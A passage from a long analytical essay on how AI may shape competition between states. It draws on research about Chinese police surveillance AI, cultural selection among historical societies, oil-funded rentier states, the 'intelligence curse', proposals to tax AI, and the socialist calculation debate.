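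First, they found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in contracts. Since something else might have caused both, they repeated the test using only the unrest predictable from local weather and unrest elsewhere in China, and found a larger effect.

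The weather also provided a test of whether the technology worked. In places where police had already acquired one standard deviation more AI, weather that usually favours unrest had a quarter less effect on it. Where police had bought surveillance cameras along with the AI, the effect fell by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests the result was not simply due to better-run local government.

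Finally, Beraja and colleagues found that in the two years after its first police contract following unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which in turn made repression more effective.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of the regime's stability, or that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI. They studied only facial-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether police contracts drew talent away from other fields. Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because police cameras supply the data it needs. Surveillance would less obviously help anyone build a better language model. Democracies can also have similar partnerships, as when American military research helped to create the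 internet.

Anthropic's warning that AI could automate repression matters partly because human enforcers are expensive. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) notes that the East German secret police had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for about 16 million people. AI could watch every citizen for a fraction of the cost. But Page also describes how citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims, and cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. AI might therefore strengthen free societies too, although Page thinks this depends on AI companies having little power to bias the answers.

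### Whether open societies can govern AI

A country might innovate well and still lose if it cannot control what it invents. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage in exercising this control. In the United States, scientists issue warnings, legislators move slowly, and the public suspects that technology executives who ask for regulation want to keep out competitors. Gardels concludes that nobody there has the authority to impose control, and that the most one can hope for is that the companies slow down voluntarily. The Chinese Communist Party has that authority and is using it.

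The argument has some force. The pledges that American AI companies made in September carry no penalties, and a system that suffered a disaster with its own AI would lose the competition however free or inventive it was. But a government that can control AI may not use that power to prevent the right dangers. Gardels quotes a list of threats by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which begins with political rumours and attacks on the country's ideology. Gardels writes that, for the Party, aligning AI with humans means aligning it with the Party. Chinese laboratories have also published few safety evaluations, which suggests that central authority has not yet produced much openness about safety.

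Open societies may be slow to act but better at noticing their mistakes, because journalists and rival companies can publish bad news. That advantage matters most if early mistakes with AI are survivable. If a single failure could be fatal, the ability to stop a project quickly would matter more.

### Whether modern societies face too little competition

All these arguments depend on competition between societies still being strong enough to reward what works. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it mostly is not. In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultural evolution needs plenty of variety and strong selection to keep up with environmental change and random drift. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly removed those that went wrong. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant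 cultures, a single worldwide elite culture has largely absorbed the nations, and cultures now hardly ever die.

Hanson thinks this harms shared norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as those about marriage and children, but not technology or business, where individuals and firms can still try new things and fail. Activists change shared norms quickly, but little now eliminates the harmful changes. Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom and thinks rising mental illness and overregulation may be others. He predicts that population and the economy will peak and then decline, and that innovation will stop. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would take over within a few centuries.

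Hanson lists democracy and leisure among the forager habits to which rich societies may be returning now that selection has weakened. If so, freedom has spread partly because societies were rich enough to sustain it, and not because it helped them win, which is a problem for the view that competition favours free societies. Millidge also says that weak competition tends to produce drift, mostly in directions people would not value.

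*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that innovation will collapse. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who built one of them, says its results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson argue that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. AI could make the dispute irrelevant by doing the research itself. Hanson has since become "a bit more optimistic" about solving the problem if broadly human-level AI arrives before civilisation declines.

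A reader of Overcoming Bias questioned whether the world's cultures are merging into one. The differences between American, Chinese and Amish rules on AI suggest that cultures still vary considerably, at least in how they use technology. The prediction about the Amish also requires a long extrapolation. Their population would reach 8 billion in about 280 years if it kept doubling every 20 years, or in about 400 years at last year's growth rate. Their high birth rate, supply of farmland and protection by their neighbours would all have to last that long.

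## How strongly past societies were selected

Hanson's forecast assumes that selection between societies was strong three hundred years ago and is weak today. The other views also depend on how strong it is. If selection is strong and fast, a society can't long keep rules that hold it back, even if its people want them, whereas a process that takes a thousand years gives governments time to notice what they are losing and respond. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but mostly in preindustrial societies.

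### How often groups disappeared

Clans in the New Guinea highlands fought often, and anthropologists recorded the results. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used these records to calculate how many groups disappeared in each generation. According to Turchin in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, one of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, among whom about 35% of men died from war. The three researchers calculated that 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct every 25 years. The Enga are known for fighting even within New Guinea, but the median rate for other groups was nearly as high, at 16.7%, with a range from 1.6% to 31.3%.

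Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that at such rates a custom that helped its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose clans without the custom have a 20% chance of dying out each generation, clans with it have a 10% chance, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1.125 (0.9/0.8) per generation. Going from 10% of clans to 90% takes about 37 generations, or 930 years. If clans with the custom never died out and the others died out at the median rate, the same spread would take about 600 years. In the two-system model, this faster case corresponds to a growth gap of only 0.7 percentage points a year.

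These clans seldom died out physically. Richerson and Boyd, who co-wrote the 1995 study, later explained with Henrich in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2003) that most members of a defeated clan survived and found refuge in other clans. They added that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the winners had. The estimate therefore shows how fast selection could have spread a useful custom, but not that it spread any particular one.

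Richerson and colleagues consider the Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, more informative. The Nuer had different customs from the Dinka about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. These customs helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes, so they could bring more fighters to a dispute. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense and absorbed many of the people they defeated.

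The strength of selection also depends on the size of the groups one counts. New Guinea's clans often disappeared, but the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin explains that mountains and forest kept wars small, so clans mostly fought and replaced neighbours who shared their language and much of their culture. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, single language groups spread over thousands of kilometres. Similarly, AI companies can overtake each other every few months while the rules of the country where they operate stay the same.

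### War and the spread of large states

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated competition between much larger groups. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square starts as an independent community, which may have some "ultrasocial" traits, such as a professional bureaucracy, formal schooling or trust in people from other ethnic groups. These traits hold large states together, but they burden the communities that have them, so a community loses a trait much more easily than it gains one. If a community had a 0.01% chance of gaining a trait each year and a 1% chance of losing it, only about 1% of communities would have the trait in the long run.

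War can make the traits common. In the simulation, a state's power is

P = 1 + βUS

Here S is the number of squares the state holds, U is the average number of ultrasocial traits in them, and β is a constant. Defenders in mountains get extra power. If Pₐ is the attacker's power and P_d the defender's, an attack succeeds with probability

(Pₐ − P_d) / (Pₐ + P_d)

and always fails if the attacker is weaker. Suppose β is 1 and two states hold ten squares each. If the attacker averages three traits and the defender two, their powers are 31 and 21, and the attack succeeds 19% of the time. Mountains that added 8 to the defender's power would reduce this to about 3%.

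A successful attacker annexes the defender's square and may replace the square's traits with its own. Replacement becomes more likely as the attacker acquires military technologies, such as chariots and cavalry, which start beside the steppe and spread outwards. States can also break up, especially if they are large and have few ultrasocial traits.

To test the simulation, Turchin and colleagues mapped every historical state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, at 100-year intervals from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares had belonged to such a state in each of three eras. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in these counts. Without the effect of mountains it explained 48%, and without the effect of military technology only 16%. When the technologies started in random places instead of beside the steppe, it explained 17%.

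This is a close fit for a model in which only four parameters matter much, but it doesn't prove that war was the main cause. In the simulation, a community can acquire another's ultrasocial traits only through conquest, so it doesn't test whether trade or voluntary copying would have done as well. Geography may also account for part of the fit. In a separate statistical analysis, Turchin and colleagues found that distance from the steppe, how long people had farmed, and elevation together explained 42% of the variation. In 2020, Turchin and Currie again found more large states near the steppe and in places with a longer history of farming, but they found no support for the popular idea that naturally productive farmland made large states more common.

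Chance may have mattered too. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, simulated the same three thousand years and had to include particular regional advances in military and farming efficiency to match the record accurately. If those advances had come elsewhere or at another time, different states might have spread.

Researchers have built few models that could settle such questions. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and quantitative work on history, lists only thirteen studies whose main contribution is a formal model. It calls a study of soil exhaustion in early farming societies the clearest case of using a model to refute an explanation.

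### Recognition and copying

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war produced modern states by driving European rulers to centralise power, raise revenue and build administrations. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, gives war a smaller role. By the early 14th century, three newer kinds of organisation were competing for the profits of long-distance trade in Europe. Sovereign territorial states such as France had a central ruler and fixed borders. City-states such as Venice had borders but often no clear ruler, and city leagues such as the Hanseatic League had neither. The city-states and leagues did very well at first, but by about 1650 the territorial state had displaced both.

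Spruyt's first explanation is that sovereign rulers could stop their subjects from free riding, or benefiting from common arrangements without contributing to them. Rulers could also gradually standardise coins, weights and measures. This made trade cheaper and gave rulers more resources for war.

A second advantage was that territorial states were more reliable partners in agreements. A king could sign on behalf of everyone within known borders, whereas a league's negotiators might not speak for all its cities, and the league could not always make its members comply. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other territorial states. As these became more common, other organisations had more reason to join or copy them, which is Spruyt's third explanation.

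Spruyt does not say how much each cause contributed, and a few cases from one continent would not be enough to estimate it. But recognition and copying can eliminate a type of organisation without military defeat. The change took roughly 350 years, somewhat less than the estimate for New Guinea, although it happened only once. Spruyt also warns against assuming that an institution exists because it was the most efficient, and does not claim that the territorial state was the best possible solution.

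Recognition favours whichever type is already common, so it works like the tipping point described earlier. However, sovereign statehood settles who has authority over a territory but not who owns its land and workshops. Monarchies, republics and communist dictatorships have all been sovereign states. Societies can therefore become alike in one respect that matters for dealing with each other and still have very different rules for their own people.

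Copying is easier to measure for machines than for institutions. The earlier finding that technology spreads faster when power is less concentrated comes from *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, *World Politics*, 2021). It is based on more than 90,000 observations of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries.

They start from the fact that new technology usually hurts somebody. Railways threaten existing carriers and machines threaten jobs, so the losers ask the government to block the new technology. Leaders can agree with little risk when their country has few serious rivals, but falling behind is more dangerous when several powers compete, so leaders then have more reason to overrule the objectors. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch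 up in ten.

Milner and Solstad found that changes in the concentration of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which supports their explanation. But the distribution of power among the major states has changed only a limited number of times in two centuries. The 90,000 observations therefore provide far fewer than 90,000 independent tests of the theory, and other changes in the same periods could have contributed to the shifts in adoption. Milner and Solstad also set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why particular countries lead or lag.

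A country can adopt a rival's technology without adopting its system. Stalin's government imported American machinery and hired American engineers while it took farms from private owners. The spread of AI between countries might not prevent one of them from becoming dominant. If one country came to hold most of the world's power, other governments might feel less pressure to overcome resistance to new technology, which would prolong that country's lead.

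### What survived

The existence of very small states is evidence that selection by conquest is now weak. Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, abolished its army in 1868 and is still independent. San Marino has survived as a republic since the Middle Ages although Italy surrounds it. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, has a seat at the United Nations. None could resist a determined attack by a larger country.

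But most small states of earlier centuries are gone. In the 18th century the Holy Roman Empire contained some three hundred territories, many of them tiny, and Liechtenstein is one of the very few that are still countries. Today's microstates have survived strong selection, partly because their neighbours find them harmless or useful. They have also adapted, for example by using a larger neighbour's currency, as Liechtenstein does with the Swiss franc and San Marino with the euro. Yet Liechtenstein's prince can still veto laws, a power few other European monarchs would dare to use. A small state can apparently keep an unusual constitution as long as its neighbours have no strong reason to object.

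In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) disputes the idea that societies advance step by step from bands and tribes to chiefdoms and states. Heldring used Seshat, a historical databank that Turchin helped create, to follow political communities over time. At every level of complexity, a community was at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or become more complex. Larger communities were not generally more complex either.

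Selection requires some variants to fail, so frequent collapse is not in itself evidence against it. States can also spread even when most of them collapse. If six of ten equally large states collapse in a century but the other four each triple in size, states will hold 20% more land than before. Heldring notes that few communities formed early states, while today only a few stateless places remain. The simulation by Turchin and colleagues measured how much territory large states held, whereas Heldring followed individual communities, so the two results can both be right.

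Heldring's other findings are harder to reconcile with strong pressure to copy the winners. Communities with states nearby were less likely to be states themselves. Heldring suggests that many knew how to form a state and chose not to, although powerful neighbours might also have stopped them.

Rich countries today also differ in how their governments employ officials. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and South Korea tend to select officials by examination and protect them from dismissal. The Nordic countries do less of both, and the English-speaking countries fall in between. Both patterns also appear among the poorest countries, so neither guarantees success. In the United States and England, comprehensive civil service reform came well after economic growth had begun. Heldring calls these comparisons tentative, and how governments employ officials may matter less for competition than who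 owns capital.

In 2021, Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets, one of his co-authors on the simulation, used Seshat to reach a different conclusion. They found long periods of apparent stability interrupted by rapid change. In their view, large changes came mainly from contact between societies, through war and competition but also through cultural exchange and selective imitation. If they are right, an average rate of selection over several centuries is a poor measure of the danger in any one decade. A set of rules might survive for generations and then disappear soon after a new weapon or a new source of growth arrives.

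*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes a more basic doubt, raised by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Selection works best when a trait passes down a clear line of descent, but people learn from many sources at once and combine what they learn. Countries do this too. Meiji Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and took much of its constitution from Prussia. When societies mix rules this way, it is hard to say which system has won, and counting the surviving systems may miss much of what has changed.

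### Whether AI rivalry is making states more alike

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) applies a broader version of Tilly's argument to the present. Wang compares how the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore have responded to competition over "sovereign AI", a country's ability to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workers and companies. The comparison draws on official statements since 2017, national AI strategies and the new institutions each government set up.

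Wang concludes that all four are strengthening the same capacities: obtaining money and data for AI, directing companies and government agencies, providing public goods such as research networks and AI education, and gathering the information they need to make policy. The more intense leaders believe the rivalry is, the more their governments invest in these capacities. Even Singapore, which Wang chose as a case where the theory seemed least likely to hold, fits the pattern.

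Countries still differ in their aims and methods. The leading AI powers help their own technology companies expand abroad and try to hold back rivals. Countries with younger AI industries negotiate with foreign companies, offering market access in the hope of getting investment and technology for their own industries.

The study gives better evidence of how rivalry might strengthen states than of how often it does. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacities, so the comparison includes no government that faced the same pressure and did nothing. China is not one of the four. Officials may also cite foreign competition to justify spending they wanted anyway. And a government that gets better at directing AI companies has not necessarily changed who owns them or who receives their profits. The American government's stake in Intel is such a change, but a small one so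 far.

AI could make selection faster by widening differences in growth. A lasting gap of 20 percentage points would produce as much selection in 22 years as the median rate of clan extinction in New Guinea would in about 600. But the gap would narrow unless the leader could keep its techniques from spreading, as in Davidson's scenario.

AI might also affect selection by making conquest easier or harder, depending on whether AI weapons help attackers or defenders more. In the simulation by Turchin and colleagues, new military technology strengthened selection because victors could more often impose their own institutions, while mountains weakened it.

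Imitation seems more likely to speed up first because it can happen quickly, as in Meiji Japan, and does not require one country to keep a large lead. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk AI before AI had produced any large gap in growth between Europe and its rivals.

Institutions have usually been harder to copy than machines, because outsiders rarely see how all the rules work together and a country can't easily try out a new legal system on a small scale. AI could help outsiders understand how the rules work together by analysing another country's laws and records. If software eventually ran most of a tax office, another government might be able to copy the office almost as easily as the software.

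Faster copying would not always make societies more alike. If a country can copy its rivals' techniques without their rules, it can keep up with their growth and has less need to change its own system, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But if the techniques work only under certain rules, for example because they require the state to collect everyone's data, the country has to copy those rules too. The Soviet Union industrialised without private ownership, so at least the machinery of the 1930s could be copied without its rivals' rules.

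## Whether states that do not need human work still serve their people

Stalin's government treated its people brutally, but it needed millions of them to run its new factories and fight in its armies. A government with AGI might need hardly anyone. Pessimists fear that looking after their people would then no longer help states compete, because it helps only while rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

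### Why rulers bargain with their people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). One essay, *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, gives three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas changed what people expected of governments, growth made welfare affordable, and states benefited from having free and educated citizens. AI should make welfare more affordable, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. But AI could remove the benefit states get from educated citizens.

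Suppose a state spends $1 on schooling, which raises what the pupils produce over their lives by $4, and it taxes 30% of that. It gets back $1.20, so even a selfish government would fund the schooling. If AI cuts that gain to $2, the state gets back only 60 cents and needs some other reason to fund it.

People who supply revenue can withhold it by striking, evading taxes or leaving. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) points out that even feudal lords depended on peasants to grow their food and on stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates, while an elite with capable robots would not depend on such workers. Carvalho presents the collapse of this mutual dependence as an extreme risk, not a forecast.

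Rulers also need security. An elite that cares only about its wealth will make concessions if

c < pL

where c is the cost of the concessions, p is the chance of a successful revolt without them, and L is what the elite would lose. If the elite owns 100 and the concessions cost 20, conceding pays only if a revolt that would take everything has more than a 20% chance of success. AI could lower p by finding dissidents early and by replacing soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

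### Mass armies and the threat of revolt

In 2000 Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this kind of bargaining to explain why European elites extended the vote. A frightened elite could promise to help the poor, but it might break the promise once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it gave poorer people lasting influence over taxes and spending. Much of their evidence is historical, including Britain's reform of 1832 and the reforms in Germany and Sweden around the end of the First World War, which all came at times of serious unrest.

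Timing alone can't rule out other causes, such as politicians competing for new voters. In a sharper test in 2015, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest in 1830, elected more supporters of reform the following year. This is good evidence that fear of violence mattered, but it covers only one reform in one country.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxation in 20 countries. They found that taxes on the rich rose most in countries that raised mass armies for the world wars, and that the spread of the vote explained much less. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, then fell to 25% by 1925, after the army had come home. The pattern is strong, but it rests largely on two wars. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the pattern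 more to fairness than to threats, because many people thought that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay more.

Factories may have strengthened ordinary people in a similar way. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites van Noort's argument that manufacturing jobs make mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. It adds that democracies responded to early 20th-century protests with social security and formal collective bargaining.

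These findings support the claim that people gained from being needed or feared, but they don't show that people lose those gains once they are no longer needed or feared, because no industrial country has yet stopped needing its population.

### Oil and democracy

The nearest test of this question is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people's work. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that a government with oil money did not have to tax its citizens, and so could more easily ignore them, buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. A 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross covered 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East.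 Researchers call this harmful effect of oil the political resource curse.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil harms democracy. Because oil states might be authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil, Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with itself as its resource income changed. They found no general tendency for oil to harm democracy.

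Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, so the first century of data offered little evidence of oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers. When the threshold for counting as a producer was set at $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

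Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. If they are right, oil did not free rulers from depending on their people until the revenue reached the treasury. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did, though large domestic companies can buy influence over a government.

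Smith and Waldner argue that even after 1980 the oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia, while those in the Middle East stayed authoritarian. Smith and Waldner add that outside the peninsula, oil may even have helped new democracies to last. They also suspect that researchers count the small oil monarchies that survived and miss comparable ones that disappeared (survivorship bias).

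Oil revenue has probably helped some dictatorships survive, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not.

### What people in oil states receive

Norway's people have received generous welfare and control over the oil money. Drago and Laine put the country's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. According to *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005), the state brought oil wealth under political control through the fund, direct involvement in production and high taxes on it. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. It also gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so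 its government still needs taxpayers.

Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Like the other Gulf monarchies, it has given citizens schools, health care and public jobs but little say in government. In Venezuela, oil helped pay for decades of elected government. Later presidents used the revenue for popular social programmes while weakening the courts and the opposition. After oil prices fell in 2014, the economy shrank by roughly three quarters in less than a decade, and more than seven million people left the country.

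Some dictators spend far more on their people than others, so political institutions alone can't explain these differences. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 but were still at 109, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023).

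Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on welfare because they feared revolution. Sultan Said at first refused to share the new oil wealth. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A Marxist rebellion in the south then threatened to spread to the whole country. In 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support and began building schools. The number of schools rose from 3 to 68 in three years. Oil paid for the schools and a larger army, and by 1976 Qaboos had defeated the rebels.

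To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at countries around the world where movements had threatened to take over the central government. They used countries without such movements to estimate how health and schooling would otherwise have developed. In oil-rich states, secondary school enrolment in the 15 years after the threat began was 15 percentage points higher than estimated, and inequality in health and education fell. They found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted only to break away.

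Rulers who hardly needed their people's taxes still provided welfare when they needed the people to accept their rule. This is encouraging only as long as revolt remains possible. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once it exists, because cutting it gives opponents a shared grievance. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers could always return to repression, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones might make uprisings hopeless.

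The Gulf also shows that a state can depend on people's work without serving them well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. They receive far less from the state than citizens do, although the economy would stop without them. The government can replace or deport foreign workers, which it cannot easily do with citizens.

### The intelligence curse

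Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean the loss of incentives to invest in people once general AI can do their work. Companies would stop hiring people who cost more than machines, and states would get their revenue from AI companies and their customers. Schools would then look like an expense with no return. Many parents would still want human teachers, but wanting them would not give a government or an unemployed parent the money to hire them.

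Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold if this share rises towards the share that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia, and most of it comes from AI. They also think a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that invested the money in more AI.

Military power might follow the same path. Drago and Laine repeat an example from MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, who say that in ancient times bronze was scarce and armed only a small elite in chariots, while iron later armed whole armies and economic inequality fell. AI weapons could be more like bronze if few people controlled them.

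Without deliberate reform, the best outcome Drago and Laine imagine is a world like a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where nobody without capital could rise far. The worst is human extinction. They argue that none of this is inevitable, and propose spreading AI widely, building tools that make human work more valuable, and making institutions more democratic.

### Where the comparison with oil is weak

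An oil state belongs to a larger economy that still runs on human work. Foreigners buy its oil because they have jobs to drive to and factories to run, and they sell it food, medicines and weapons. If every major economy were automated, there might be no such customers. Drago and Laine answer that the owners of land, energy, chips and robots could trade with one another, and might want to settle Mars or simply protect their position. Even the most isolated oil ruler depends on people somewhere, which makes AI more worrying than oil, though foreign customers have seldom made an oil ruler treat his own people well.

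Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia's plan to do so has come with reforms to its treatment of women. AI would keep improving, so a state that relied on AI for its income would have less reason to prepare its people for anything else.

Other differences between AI and oil make the comparison too gloomy. Some of oil's damage comes from swings in its price and from exports that push up a country's currency and ruin its other industries. AI might not have these effects, and it could make most goods cheaper. It also might not produce large rents. If many companies sold similar AI, competition would hold down their profits, and customers would get most of the benefit. Carvalho thought this more likely after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which showed that advanced AI could be much cheaper to build than people had assumed. But cheap AI would still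 make human work less valuable, and low prices would not give the owners of robots a reason to need workers.

### Old institutions and cheap welfare

Democracies would enter this period with courts, elections and welfare systems that people already expect to keep. Norway is evidence that such institutions can control a very large new source of income. The transfers to the elderly that Trammell and Ho mention are a weaker precedent, because pensioners can vote and most workers hope to become pensioners.

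It is uncertain how long the institutions would last without the bargain that helped to create them. A democratic government can fund schools because voters want them, even if it does not profit from them. But an elite that controlled the economy and the security forces could ignore an election, and citizens could no longer resist through strikes or mass desertion. Carvalho adds that rich families might come to feel little in common with people they never employed or met.

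Growth could make the elite more willing to concede. In the earlier example, the elite owned 100 and concessions cost 20. If AI makes the elite ten times richer and giving people the same standard of living still costs 20, conceding is worthwhile whenever a revolt has more than a 2% chance of success. A much weaker threat or a little goodwill would then be enough. But if surveillance cut the chance of a successful revolt to one in a thousand, goodwill would be the elite's only reason to concede. The calculation assumes that AI companies do not raise the cost of living by bidding up the price of land and energy.

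### Taxing AI or owning it

Even a government that wants to pay for welfare will need something to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, and less than 10% when that share is 90%.

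Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and companies would owe the government a percentage of what they bill for them. The company that runs the computers would check the number of tokens, apply a standard estimate if it could not, and inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

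The tax would apply only to AI sold to final customers, not to AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. That could leave a small tax base if people had lost their incomes and bought little. People who run models on their own computers would also be hard to tax. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries leading in AI might block the plan. Carvalho describes another way to escape taxation. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits and its workers' wages. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

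Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to do so. In support, they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman. A deeper limitation is that a token tax would give the state money for welfare but no reason to spend it that way, so a government that lived on the tax would be rather like a rentier state.

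Public ownership has the same weakness if the state holds the shares. According to Andersen and Ross, government takeovers of oil in the 1970s made dictatorships harder to replace. A public AI fund could work well in a country like Norway and still strengthen a dictator elsewhere. Citizens would keep more bargaining power if they controlled the shares or machines themselves, as Trammell and Ho propose, and the state could not simply confiscate them.

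The size of the payments may also matter. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) found that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people did the most to prevent violence. A small dividend from AI companies might therefore be more likely to lead to conflict than no dividend at all.

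### Too much state or too little

People who live on transfers need a state that can collect money from the owners of AI, but they also need to be able to control that state. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state that overpowers society and a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a free society out of this corridor in either direction.

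A government could use AI to watch people continuously and enforce every law strictly. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that let cars roll through stop signs, as human drivers often do when a junction is empty. Police usually overlook this when people do it, but software leaves a record of every case. If AI also replaced officials, a few people at the top could direct the whole administration without depending on the loyalty or conscience of subordinates.

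AI could instead weaken the state if citizens, companies and criminals adopted it faster than governments did. They might use it to hide money in financial arrangements too complex for officials to follow, invent false identities or organise insurrections. A state weakened in this way could not collect a token tax or guarantee anyone's dividend. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is. One country could suffer from both if its government watched the poor closely but could not tax the rich.

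They recommend stronger privacy technology, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, which would presumably make it harder for AI companies to buy influence over them in advance. But protecting against one danger can increase the other. Strong encryption that keeps the police from reading people's messages could also hide taxable AI use. Irwin and colleagues want their token audits to preserve privacy, but a government with access to the records would know a good deal about who was using AI and how much.

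## Whether AI makes central planning able to compete with markets

A government that audited every sale of AI would know one part of its economy in detail. If AI let it know the rest equally well, it might direct production itself instead of taxing the companies that do. Communist states tried this for much of the 20th century through central planning, in which one authority decides what the country will make and which factories get the materials. Most gave it up, and the waste it caused is a common explanation for why market economies outlasted the Soviet Union. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether planners could ever do better.

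### Prices without owners

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted that a socialist state could have something like shop prices. If it gave everyone coupons for the same goods, beer drinkers would swap with teetotallers, and the rates at which they swapped would show what people wanted. But he argued that because the state would own every mine, machine and factory, nobody would buy or sell them. Without prices for these things, planners could not compare the costs of different ways of producing something.

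Mises gives the example of a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machines. A private company would convert all of these into money and see whether the savings exceeded the cost. Planners would have only a list of quantities that they could not add up.

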